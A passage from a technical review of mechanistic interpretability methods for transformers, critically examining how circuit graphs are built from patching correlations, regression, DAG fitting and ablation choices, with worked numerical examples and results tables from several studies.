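| Direct influence | Average of E_uv − E_u, where E_uv is the effect of restoring both states | One for each pair and prompt |

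Patching one state at a time takes 120 runs per prompt, or 12,000 for 100 prompts. Measuring direct influence would take another 714,000 runs, because sorting the states allows 7,140 pairs per prompt. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri therefore build full graphs only from the two kinds of correlation. They patch pairs of states only to check selected edges. In every graph, each node keeps the five outgoing edges with the largest absolute weights, whether positive or negative.

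The patch effects of two states can be highly correlated even if neither state influences the other. Suppose restoring u always recovers half of the gap between the corrupted and the clean run, and restoring v always recovers a quarter. On three prompts with gaps of 2, 4 and 6 points, the effects of u are 1, 2 and 3, and those of v are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The correlation is 1 because both effects are proportional to the gap. Yet u and v could be at different tokens in the same layer, where neither can affect the other.

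Partial correlation removes some of these links. If u has a correlation of 0.8 with both v and w, and v and w have a correlation of 0.64, the partial correlation between v and w given u is zero. But adjusting for u can also create links. If v and w are uncorrelated and each has a correlation of 0.6 with u, their partial correlation given u is −0.36/0.64, or about −0.56.

The estimates are also fragile here because 100 prompts are too few to determine how 120 lists vary together, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. The calculation needs one, so the researchers use ridge regularisation, which adds a constant to the matrix's diagonal. The weights therefore depend partly on that constant.

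Both kinds of correlation are symmetric, so sorting alone determines the direction of each arrow. If the state at layer 3, token 8 correlates strongly with the state at layer 4, token 2, the graph gets an arrow from the first to the second, even though the second state is at an earlier token.

### How many of the sorted pairs are possible

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri write that their rule makes the graphs respect the flow of information through the transformer. But with 12 layers and 10 tokens, almost half of the pairs it allows break the forward order:

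| Arrow that sorting allows | Number of pairs | Can it carry influence? |
|---|---|---|
| To a later layer, same or later token | 66 × 55 = 3,630 | Yes |
| To a later layer, earlier token | 66 × 45 = 2,970 | No |
| Same layer, later token | 12 × 45 = 540 | No |
| Total | 120 × 119 / 2 = 7,140 | |

With 12 layers and 10 tokens, there are 66 ways to choose an earlier and a later layer, and 55 ways to choose a source token no later than the destination token, 45 of which use two different tokens. This gives 66 × 55 = 3,630 possible edges. Only the 11 × 55 = 605 edges that join neighbouring layers can be direct effects between residual states.

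The paper doesn't report how many edges in its finished graphs are impossible. The share could be above or below half, depending on where the strong correlations are. But keeping five edges per node makes some impossible edges hard to avoid. A state in the last layer has no later layer to point to, so all its outgoing edges stay within that layer. The first five tokens there can have five such edges each, and the next four can have four, three, two and one, for up to 35 impossible edges in each graph.

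Replacing the sorting rule with the forward order would exclude all of these edges. It would also reduce the number of runs needed for a full direct-influence graph from 714,000 to 363,000 for each type of corruption.

### What the direct-influence weight measures

The direct-influence formula uses interventions on both states, and Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri treat it as the causal standard that the correlations approximate. They take a large positive weight from u to v to mean that v mediates part of u's effect on the output, but simple arithmetic on invented models gives the opposite result.

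Suppose u affects the output only through v, and v has no other relevant input. Restoring either one raises the logit by 2 points. Restoring both also raises it by 2 points, because restoring u already restores v. The weight is therefore 2 − 2 = 0, even though v mediates the whole effect.

Suppose u and v are independent and each adds 1 point. Restoring both adds 2 points, so the weight is 2 − 1 = 1, even though v mediates nothing.

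The formula measures how much v adds once u is restored. In a third model, u adds 1 point directly and 2 points through v, and v gets another 3 points from elsewhere. Restoring u gives 3 points, restoring v gives 5, and restoring both gives 6. The weight is 6 − 3 = 3, which is the part of v's effect that doesn't come from u.

The final residual state at the last token is an extreme case. The model computes its prediction from this state alone, so every effect on the output passes through it, and restoring it always closes the whole gap. If the gap is 5 points, an edge from u to this state has weight 5 − E_u, so the edges from states with smaller effects get larger weights. An edge from a state with an effect of 4 points gets a weight of 1, and an edge from a state with no effect gets a weight of 5.

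A better test restores u while holding v at its corrupted value. Any effect that remains must have reached the output by a route that avoids v. Subtracting it from u's total effect leaves the mediated part, at least when effects simply add up:

| Model | Restore u | Restore v | Restore both | Direct-influence weight | Restore u, hold v corrupted | Mediated part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v carries all of u's effect | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
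| u and v are independent | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| v carries part of u's effect | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Either u or v is enough | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In the last row, u and v are backups for each other, and neither influences the other. The first three measurements are the same as for full mediation, so distinguishing the two cases requires the run that holds v at its corrupted value.

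This test follows definitions from causal theory. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines the natural direct effect as the change in an outcome when the cause changes but the mediator keeps the value it had before. This effect and path-specific effects are hard to measure in patients but not in a language model, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt.

Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect can give the wrong indirect effect when the direct and indirect effects don't sum to the total. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works for them only with aspirin. If the aspirin stays at its pre-treatment level of zero, the drug has no effect, so its natural direct effect is zero. Giving aspirin without the drug does nothing, so the natural indirect effect is also zero. The subtraction would assign the whole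 benefit to the aspirin, although the patient needs both.

A researcher can measure the indirect effect separately by recording the value v takes when u is restored, then rerunning the corrupted prompt with only v set to that value. Like path patching, this gives exactly zero for any pair that the forward order rules out.

### Checking selected edges with paired patches

The paper's paired-patching experiment compares four groups of 50 edges: those with the highest co-influence, those with the highest partial correlation, random edges, and edges with low co-influence. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri ranked the edges on one half of the prompts and tested them on the other half. An influence score measures how much the source affects the activation at the destination. They also report a mediation score:

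| Edges | Influence on the destination | Edges with significant influence | Mediation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest co-influence | 0.373 | 50 of 50 | 0.018 |
| Highest partial correlation | 0.305 | 45 of 50 | 0.053 |
| Random | 0.122 | 29 of 50 | 0.073 |
| Low co-influence | 0.102 | 33 of 50 | 0.112 |

The edges with high correlations have about three times as much influence as the others. This is the best evidence in the paper that its graphs contain real causal connections, because it measures the effect at the destination. It also suggests that the strongest correlations mostly occur between pairs that the forward order allows.

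However, this comparison is easier to pass than it looks. If the random edges came evenly from all 7,140 sorted pairs, only about 25 of the 50 could carry any influence. The correlation methods can also easily pick out links between neighbouring residual states at the same token, because each layer only adds to the stream. The state at layer 10 is mostly a copy of the state at layer 9, so the two should have similar patch effects, and patching one will change the other. In a smaller check of ten candidate edges, the top ones did cluster at the last token in layers 9 to 11. A stricter control would compare the selected edges with random edges that obey the forward order and span the same number of layers and tokens.

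The mediation scores show the opposite pattern. They are lowest on average for the edges with the highest co-influence, but they vary a lot within most groups. The mediation formula subtracts the effect of v from the joint effect, whereas the formula for direct influence subtracts the effect of u. The mediation score therefore measures how much u adds once v is restored. In the invented models, it is 0 when v carries all of u's effect and 1 when the two are independent. A low score can mean either strong mediation or a source that has no effect on the output, and the mediation scores can't support either conclusion without the separate effects of u.

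### Telling two corruptions apart

For the classification tests, Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri built many graphs for each type of corruption, each from a random sample of prompts. They trained a classifier on 32 graphs per corruption and tested it on 32 more built from different prompts. They did this with three random seeds.

They first compared two sets of prompts. In one, a new name replaces one of the original names, and in the other, the two original names are swapped throughout. A classifier given only surface features of the text, such as how often each name appears, told the two sets apart every time, so the graphs could have separated them without capturing anything about the model.

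The second comparison removes this shortcut. For the example about Alice and Bob, trading the names gives "Bob gave Alice a book. Alice thanked", and changing only the second subject gives "Alice gave Bob a book. Alice thanked". Both corrupted prompts contain "Alice" twice and "Bob" once. Chance accuracy is 0.5 in both comparisons:

| What the classifier sees | New name vs traded names | Traded names vs second subject changed |
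|---|---|---|
| Surface features of the prompt | 1.000 | 0.550 |
| Raw patch effects, no graph | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Co-influence graph: which edges exist, and their signs | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Co-influence graph: local patterns of connections | 0.912 | 1.000 |
| Co-influence graph with shuffled edges | 0.505 | 0.500 |

Shuffling gives the edges random destinations but keeps their weights. Accuracy then falls to chance, so the classifier depends on which states the edges connect. This doesn't show that the edges are causal, because shuffling would have the same effect if they were only correlations that differed reliably between the two corruptions.

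The raw patch effects do as well as the graphs or better, so drawing edges adds no accuracy. The most accurate graph version also takes more space, with a slot for each of the 14,280 ordered pairs of states, while the raw classifier uses 120 numbers. A compressed version with 1,024 slots was nearly as accurate in the first comparison, at 0.995.

The forward order could explain the perfect scores in the second comparison. Patching has no effect before the first word that differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. That word is the second subject in one corruption and the first name in the other, so a classifier could separate the two corruptions just by checking where the patch effects begin, even when the number of names is matched.

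The researchers repeated the second comparison without the direction rule, and the main accuracies stayed at 1.000. They correctly conclude that this classification result doesn't depend on the rule, but this is weak evidence about the rule itself. With a symmetric weight, dropping the rule gives the classifier no new measurements, and because accuracy was perfect in both versions, it couldn't reveal a difference between them. A classifier can also use an impossible edge just as effectively as a real one if the edge appears more often under one corruption. Every impossible edge would still mislead someone who follows the arrows to learn how the model computes its answer.

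Harder tests with four combinations of task and corruption, where chance is 0.25, leave more room for differences. With two IOI corruptions and two tasks about repeated tokens, signed edges reached 0.750, raw patch effects 0.758 and surface features 0.500. When a greater-than task replaced one of the IOI corruptions, signed edges reached 0.729, raw effects 0.758 and surface features 0.763. The graphs clearly contain information, but in the second test the surface features of the prompts were at least as informative. The paper reports no version of these tests without the direction rule.

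The choice of edge formula also changes the shape of the graph. In the first IOI comparison, a classifier using local patterns of connections scored 0.912 with co-influence and 0.552 with partial correlation. With signed edges, the scores were almost equal, at 1.000 and 0.990. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri present their results as a pilot, and note that many samples from two corruptions can't show whether the method works across independent circuits.

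### Learning edges from activations in layer order

Patching isn't the only source of data for such graphs. Other methods record activations during ordinary forward passes and fit a graph to them. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, use sparse linear regression, which predicts each component's activation from the others and sets most weights to zero. Their method, CircuitLasso, minimises

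‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁

X holds the activations, with a row for each component and a column for each prompt, and A holds the edge weights. The first term measures the prediction error, and the second penalises large weights. Yin and colleagues fix an edge's weight at zero unless the edge runs forward in the order of computation, with attention before the MLP in each layer. This rule sets the direction of every edge, so the regression only determines which forward edges exist.

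Given a correct layer order, plain regression can match gradient methods on small models. The CircuitLasso paper tested this approach on InterpBench, a set of small transformers with known circuits. Across 16 of these models and an IOI model, CircuitLasso's graphs differed from the true circuit by 3.16 edges on average, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. Most of CircuitLasso's errors were missing edges. It took 16 seconds per model, while EAP-IG took 49.

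A graph of sparse features in GPT-2 small links a feature for hunger or thirst in layer 11 to a feature for words ending in "-self" in layer 12. Yin and colleagues call this correlation spurious, and think it probably arises because the two ideas often occur in the same sentences. No ordering rule would rule out the link, since layer 11 comes before layer 12, but the error would show up if one ablated the hunger feature and checked whether the "-self" feature changed.

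They also describe an edge from an eating feature in layer 8 to a hunger feature in layer 9 as seemingly anti-causal, since people get hungry before they eat. But a model need not compute features in the order that events happen in the world. Text about someone eating is evidence that the person was hungry, so a model could compute the eating feature first and use it to compute the hunger feature.

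In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn a simpler graph that replaces thousands of connections between neurons with a few hidden factors. Each factor is a number computed from one group of neurons (its parents) and used to predict another group (its children). They aim for a causal abstraction, a small model whose behaviour under interventions matches the full network's.

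In a network with layers, all of a factor's parents must lie in earlier layers than all of its children. During training, each possible link between a neuron and a factor has a strength between 0 and 1. Saulus and colleagues add up the strengths in each layer and penalise every combination that breaks the rule:

penalty for one factor = Σ (parent strength in layer p) × (child strength in layer c), summed over all p ≥ c

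Suppose a factor has parent strengths of 0.9 in layer 1 and 0.2 in layer 3, and child strengths of 0.8 in layer 2 and 0.5 in layer 3. The parents in layer 1 cause no penalty. The parents in layer 3 add 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the children in layer 2 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for the children in layer 3, for a total of 0.26. Training can remove the penalty by dropping the parents in layer 3.

Unlike layer-then-token sorting, this rule also excludes edges within a layer. It doesn't refer to tokens, which the networks that Saulus and colleagues study don't have. A version for transformers would also have to exclude edges from later tokens to earlier ones.

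The method can recover the right factors when its assumptions hold. One assumption is that every factor has at least one neuron that feeds only that factor and at least one that depends only on it. The researcher must also know the number of factors in advance. On artificial data with 16 to 128 variables, the correlation between learned and true factors averaged 0.83 when at least one side of each factor's connections was linear, and 0.63 when both sides were nonlinear.

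Saulus and colleagues also tried the method on five small neural networks trained to decide whether a number is divisible by 6. Each network had 96 neurons in three hidden layers. The researchers looked for three factors and expected to find divisibility by 2 and by 3, which together determine divisibility by 6. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. On a measure that also detects nonlinear relations, the match was 0.55 for divisibility by 6 and 0.32 for divisibility by 3, compared with at most 0.14 for irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 7.

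The networks clearly represent whether a number is even, but the evidence for the rest of the expected algorithm is weaker. The comparison also covers only what the factors represent. The researchers leave it to future work to test whether changing a factor inside a network changes the output as the graph predicts.

### A graph inside one layer

The order of computation can give an edge its direction only if the nodes are in different layers. In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) take all their nodes from layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. They average each prompt's residual states over its tokens, train a sparse autoencoder on the averages, and use the 64 most frequently active features as nodes. For each of three reasoning datasets, they fit a graph that models each feature's activity as a weighted sum of other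 features' activities. The graphs have 226 to 260 edges.

Meherab and colleagues want to learn which features interact during reasoning, and in what order. But residual states in the same layer can't influence each other, and averaging over tokens also removes the token order. An edge in this graph can therefore show only that two features tend to be active on the same prompts, perhaps because an earlier layer activates both.

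The method does require the graph to have no loops. It starts from the prediction error and adds a penalty of

h(W) = tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − 64

where W holds the edge weights, W ∘ W squares each of them, and tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting matrix. The exponential adds up paths of every length, and the diagonal picks out those that return to their start. With only an edge of 0.5 from A to B, the penalty is zero. Adding an edge of 0.4 back from B to A creates a loop and raises the penalty to about 0.04. Deleting either edge brings it back to zero, so the penalty doesn't favour one direction over the other.

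The prediction error is lower for one direction, but the reason has little to do with cause and effect. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) shows that, for two variables, this kind of fit produces an arrow from the variable with lower variance to the one with higher variance. The error for an arrow from A to B is the variance of A, which nothing predicts, plus the part of B's variance that A doesn't explain.

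Suppose A has a variance of 1, B has a variance of 4, and their correlation is 0.5, so each explains a quarter of the other's variance:

| | Error for A → B | Error for B → A | Arrow chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 1 + 3 = 4 | 4 + 0.75 = 4.75 | A → B |
| A multiplied by 3 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 4 + 6.75 = 10.75 | B → A |
| Both scaled to a variance of 1 | 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 | 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 | Neither |

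Changing the units of A reverses the arrow. The scale of an autoencoder feature is also partly arbitrary, because doubling a feature's activity and halving its direction vector leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Meherab and colleagues do not describe putting the features on a common scale, so the variances may well determine many of their arrows.

Rescaling every feature to the same variance would remove this bias without revealing the true direction. Reisach and colleagues found that several methods of this kind recovered simulated graphs well from the original data but failed when the data was standardised. Observational data often can't determine the direction anyway. For example, the chains A → B → C and C → B → A imply the same pattern of dependence, as does a graph in which B causes both A and C. CircuitLasso uses a similar regression but avoids this problem because the layer order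 is fixed in advance.

To test their graphs, Meherab and colleagues introduce a Causal Fidelity Score. They take the features with the most outgoing edges, set each to zero, and compare the resulting change in its neighbours with the change from zeroing a random feature. A score of 1 means no difference. Features chosen by their graphs average 5.65, compared with 3.38 for features chosen by variance and 2.48 for those chosen by activity.

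However, they make this change only in the fitted equations, not in GPT-2 Medium. Setting a feature to zero in the equations changes each neighbour's predicted value by the feature's activity times the edge weight. The score therefore measures whether features with many edges also have large weights in the same fit, and it would be the same even if every edge were spurious.

Random features without outgoing edges raise the score further. Such a feature changes nothing, so the ratio would be enormous if the researchers didn't cap it at 10. They report that many comparisons reach the cap. If half the random features had no outgoing edges and the other half had the same effect as the selected ones, the average would already be (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5.

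Dropping the penalty on loops lowered the score to about 4.2, which Meherab and colleagues take as a sign that the penalty helps recover a plausible causal order. The score comes from the fitted equations, so it can't confirm any order in the model. An ablation in GPT-2 Medium itself could confirm one only if the graphs also had nodes in other layers.

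## Whether the graphs stay the same across inputs, metrics and methods

A discovered graph depends on the prompts, the values that replace removed activations, the output measure and the search algorithm, as well as on the model. For example, ACDC found the negative heads of the IOI circuit when the output measure was KL divergence, but not when it was logit difference. To learn how much of a graph comes from these experimental choices, researchers have to change them one at a time and rebuild the graph after each change.

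### Circuits for different tasks share most components

Li and Subramani tested whether circuits are consistent, meaning the same nodes recur across examples of one task, and specific, meaning they differ between tasks. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: IOI, addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

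For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of nodes with the highest EAP-IG or RelP scores. A task's circuit consists of the nodes that appear in at least half of these lists. They then set each circuit's nodes to zero and measured accuracy on every task. The nodes were either heads and MLP blocks or single MLP neurons:

| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
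|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: median share of an example's nodes that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity: extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent across examples, but removing another task's circuit harms performance on a task nearly as much as removing the task's own circuit. Few neurons recur across examples in circuits built from neurons, though these circuits are specific to their task. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons.

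Some of the similarity between tasks follows from the size of the circuits. MLP blocks make up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma 2 models. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, so a circuit containing a tenth of the components has 23. If 21 of those 23 are MLP blocks, any two circuits must share at least 16 MLP blocks, whatever the tasks.

The study also compares only nodes, so if two tasks used the same MLP blocks but connected them differently, their circuits would still count as identical.

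In Li and Subramani's experiments, the scoring method changed the circuits more than the task did. They measure overlap as the number of nodes in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG's and RelP's circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

### Different edges for the same task

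*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* keeps the task fixed and changes the words. Each prompt has five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again, and the model has to predict the target next. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training text, and added a fifth condition that mixes the bands. They ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

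| Model | Edge overlap, same condition | Edge overlap, different conditions | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

An overlap of 0.385 means that two circuits of equal size share about 56% of their edges. New prompts with words from the same band therefore change the edges almost as much as prompts with words from another band. Yet the circuits work nearly as well in the other conditions as in their own.

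The largest model, Pythia-1.4b, is an exception to these averages. Its circuits found on the two bands of common words scored 71.7% on the two bands of rare words, while circuits found on those rare words scored 79.9% and 85.9% on their own bands. The researchers attribute the difference to size, since the circuits for rare words have more edges, but the circuits are still not fully interchangeable.

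The researchers also added the edges unique to one condition to the edges that all five conditions share. The average gain in accuracy on the other conditions was 81–97% of the gain on that condition. However, the reported gains equal the whole gap between the shared edges and the full circuit. In a separate analysis, edges that at least three conditions share account for almost all of that gap, so it is unclear how much the unique edges contribute.

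To check that their tests could detect two mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules. The first token determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or give a memorised answer. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and memorised answers on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of only 0.211, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect a large difference in mechanism, but they could still miss a subtle one.

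In a smaller repeat on subject-verb agreement, circuits with different edges also worked across word frequencies. The circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, so the size difference may be specific to copying.

The search method mattered much more than the words. On the copying task, EAP-IG's circuits overlapped with ACDC's by 0.28 to 0.60. With the same number of edges in Pythia-1.4b, ACDC's circuits scored 0.88 and EAP-IG's only 0.02. The researchers had kept EAP-IG's top-scoring edges without checking that they formed connected paths. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to recover at least half of the model's accuracy.

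Some faithfulness tests also barely check the edges. Suppose a circuit contains A → B but not A → C. A source-level test leaves all of A's outgoing edges intact, including A → C, because at least one of them is in the circuit, whereas an edge-level test keeps only A → B. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges that all conditions share scored about 0.12 on the edge-level test and 0.97 on the source-level test. A high source-level score can therefore support the choice of components but not the choice of edges between them.

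### How much cancels across positions

In these circuits, ACDC decided whether to keep or remove each edge for all tokens at once. To look for differences between tokens that this would hide, the researchers also used EAP-IG to score each edge separately at every token. Summing each edge's signed scores across tokens kept 87–93% of the total absolute score, and the other 7–13% cancelled because some edges had positive scores at some tokens and negative scores at others.

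That seems to conflict with Haklay and colleagues, who had called cancellation "larger than previously assumed" after it changed 17.1% of the top edges on IOI. But they measured changes in a ranking, and a small loss of total score can change a ranking a lot. Take three edges with invented scores at two tokens:

| Edge | Scores | Sum of absolute scores | Absolute value of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
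| P | 10, 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Q | 5, −1 | 6 | 4 |
| R | 4.5, 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Total | | 20.5 | 18.5 |

Only about 10% of the total cancels, but the top two edges change from P and Q to P and R.

The copying task also leaves less room for cancellation, because its clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the last five words and 64–74% of the attribution falls on the final one. Several tokens are important in the IOI circuit, so the 7–13% figure may not apply to it.

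Pooling tokens could also make the circuits look more interchangeable than they are. If two conditions use the same edge at different tokens, a pooled circuit keeps that edge at both tokens. The researchers found small differences of this kind between conditions, but they did not test circuits with separate edges for each token.

### What replaces a removed edge

Common replacements for the value that a removed edge carries are zero, the average value over many prompts, and a resampled value from another randomly chosen prompt. In this invented example, four components send values to the output, and a search keeps an edge if replacing its value changes the output by at least 1.5 on average:

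| Sender | Value it sends | What the output adds | Change with zero | Change with mean | Change with resampled value | Change with best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 6 | The value | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 or −3, equally often | Its absolute value | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 or 4, equally often | The value | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0 on nine prompts in ten, otherwise 10 | The value | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1 |
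| Edges kept | | | A, B, C | B, C, D | C, D | C |

The model is the same in every column, but each replacement method gives a different graph. Replacing A's value with zero makes A look important because A supplies a constant that the output needs. Replacing B's value with its mean sets it to zero, a value that B never sends. Resampling sometimes sets D to its rare value of 10 on a prompt where D should be 0.

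The last column uses the idea behind optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). They distinguish the damage a replacement does by deleting information about the prompt from the damage it can do by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. In an IOI prompt, for example, a resampled value might indicate the wrong name.

Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones on average. The constant is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about any particular one. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can change the predictions less on average. Resampling, for instance, picks a constant at random for each prompt, and the average change over those constants can't be smaller than the change from the best one.

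Li and Janson start the constant at the mean and improve it by gradient descent. For the median component on IOI in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. By their reasoning, most of the importance that the older methods measured came from spoofing. They also report that optimal ablation finds smaller circuits that match the model's predictions better.

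But optimal ablation measures only how much the model needs the information that varies between prompts, so a component can score low even when the model can't do without it. In the example, component A scores zero even though the output needs its 6. The best constant also depends on the task, so a different set of prompts can still give a different graph.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used corrupted values in its ACDC search, then retested the resulting circuits with other replacement values. With corrupted values outside the circuit, average accuracy ranged from 0.42 to 0.96 across models. With mean values it ranged from 0.14 to 0.68, and with zeros the three largest models fell to near chance. The paper did not repeat the search with these other values, but its results show that a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing the replacement value.

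### Ranking components without corrupted prompts

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, want to avoid the choice of a corrupted prompt altogether. They cite earlier studies in which different corruptions led to different components. Their alternative, spectral circuit analysis (SCA), looks for what stays the same across paraphrases and prompts:

1. Take 100 prompts for a task and write five paraphrases of each.
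2. Compute how the task loss would change with each of the model's weights, and average these gradients over the paraphrases of each prompt.
3. For the attention heads in each layer, and separately for the MLP, find the few directions that account for 95% of the averaged gradients' squared size. The tool for this is singular value decomposition.
4. Score each head or MLP matrix by its share of those directions, adjusted for its number of weights, times how well the gradients of different prompts agree in direction.

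Suppose a layer has two heads with one weight each, and the averaged gradients for two prompts are (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5). The squares add up to 18 for the first head and 0.5 for the second, so the first head's direction accounts for 97% of the total. The first head gets the whole share, and the second gets none because its direction falls outside the 95%.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the ten heads that SCA ranks highest all belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, and so do EAP-IG's top ten. Over the full ranking, however, SCA's average precision is 0.694, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for EAP and its variants. A score of 1 would mean that all 26 known heads come first. SCA ranks the induction and duplicate-token heads too low.

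The evidence that SCA is more consistent is limited. In a separate test, SCA's average precision stayed between 0.65 and 0.68 as the number of paraphrases rose from 2 to 15. But Zhang and colleagues' main comparison with patching methods measures how well each ranking finds heads that affect the output, not how much it changes with the prompts. The comparison still uses corrupted prompts to measure those effects. In Pythia-160M, the components that SCA marked as specific to IOI had almost no measured effect on IOI.

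SCA also scores only components, so it can't replace a method that finds edges, but it could provide nodes for path patching to connect.

### Several graphs, one mechanism

If several graphs pass the same faithfulness test, passing it can't show that any one of them is *the* circuit. In the four-node ACDC example, changing the order of the tests gave two different graphs with the same score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a stronger demonstration by Méloux and colleagues (2025), who examined every possible circuit in small networks trained on logical functions. They found several circuits that reproduced a network perfectly, and several valid interpretations of the same circuit. The 75 copying circuits suggest that larger models have the same problem.

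One reply is that the graphs may be different samples of a single mechanism, which becomes visible in a coarser description. On the copying task, that mechanism is the pairing of previous-token heads with induction heads, and between 85% and 100% of it appears in the circuits for all five conditions. In the four larger models, the edges shared by at least three conditions alone recover nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

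The researchers also transferred residual states at the last token between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the transferred state at least 94% of the time. This result is weaker support for a shared mechanism, because the transfers worked best in late layers, where two different mechanisms could already have produced the same state.

Describing circuits more coarsely can hide differences between tasks. Li and Subramani found that, at the level of heads and MLP blocks, even addition and science questions have similar circuits. A coarse account therefore needs to make a prediction that would be false for another task. The copying account does this by specifying which tokens each type of head should attend to. Shared components also aren't enough to show that two circuits work the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work by Franco and colleagues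 in which the same IOI head keeps its general role but carries different signals for different sentence templates.

The model itself may also contain several independent routes to the answer. When the researchers corrupted a circuit's edges and left all other edges intact, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the rest. A complete second route outside the circuit should have produced some correct answers, unless the corrupted values disrupted it too. The circuits more likely share essential edges and differ in edges that can substitute for one another. Researchers would have to ablate several circuits together to settle this.

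### Impossible, idle and missing edges

Two graphs that disagree can't both be complete and exact, but the disagreement doesn't reveal what is wrong with either. An edge can be impossible under the forward order. It can be possible but idle, meaning that the source has no direct influence on the destination. Or a real edge can be missing. Each fault needs its own test:

| Fault | How it can arise | What happens when the search is repeated | How to detect it |
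|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible edge | A sorting rule allows an edge to an earlier token | It can appear every time | Compare the layers and tokens of the two nodes |
| Idle edge | Two nodes correlate because both depend on a third | It can appear every time if the correlation is stable | Patch the source, hold the nodes in between fixed, and measure the destination |
| Missing edge | The search deletes one of two redundant routes | It may appear in one run and not in the next | Remove the other route, then test the edge again |

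Repeating a search therefore helps most with missing edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that most runs select. Combining runs this way raised accuracy on the copying task by about five percentage points. But a majority vote can discard real edges, because if two routes are equally good and each run keeps one at random, the vote will drop one of them. Of the edges that appeared in only one condition, 87–93% also appeared in only one of the three runs. The runs alone can't show which of these edges are idle and which belong to a redundant route.

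A circuit can be faithful and still have all three faults. Keeping an impossible or idle edge doesn't change the output, because no direct influence passes along that edge, and leaving out a redundant route may not change the output either.
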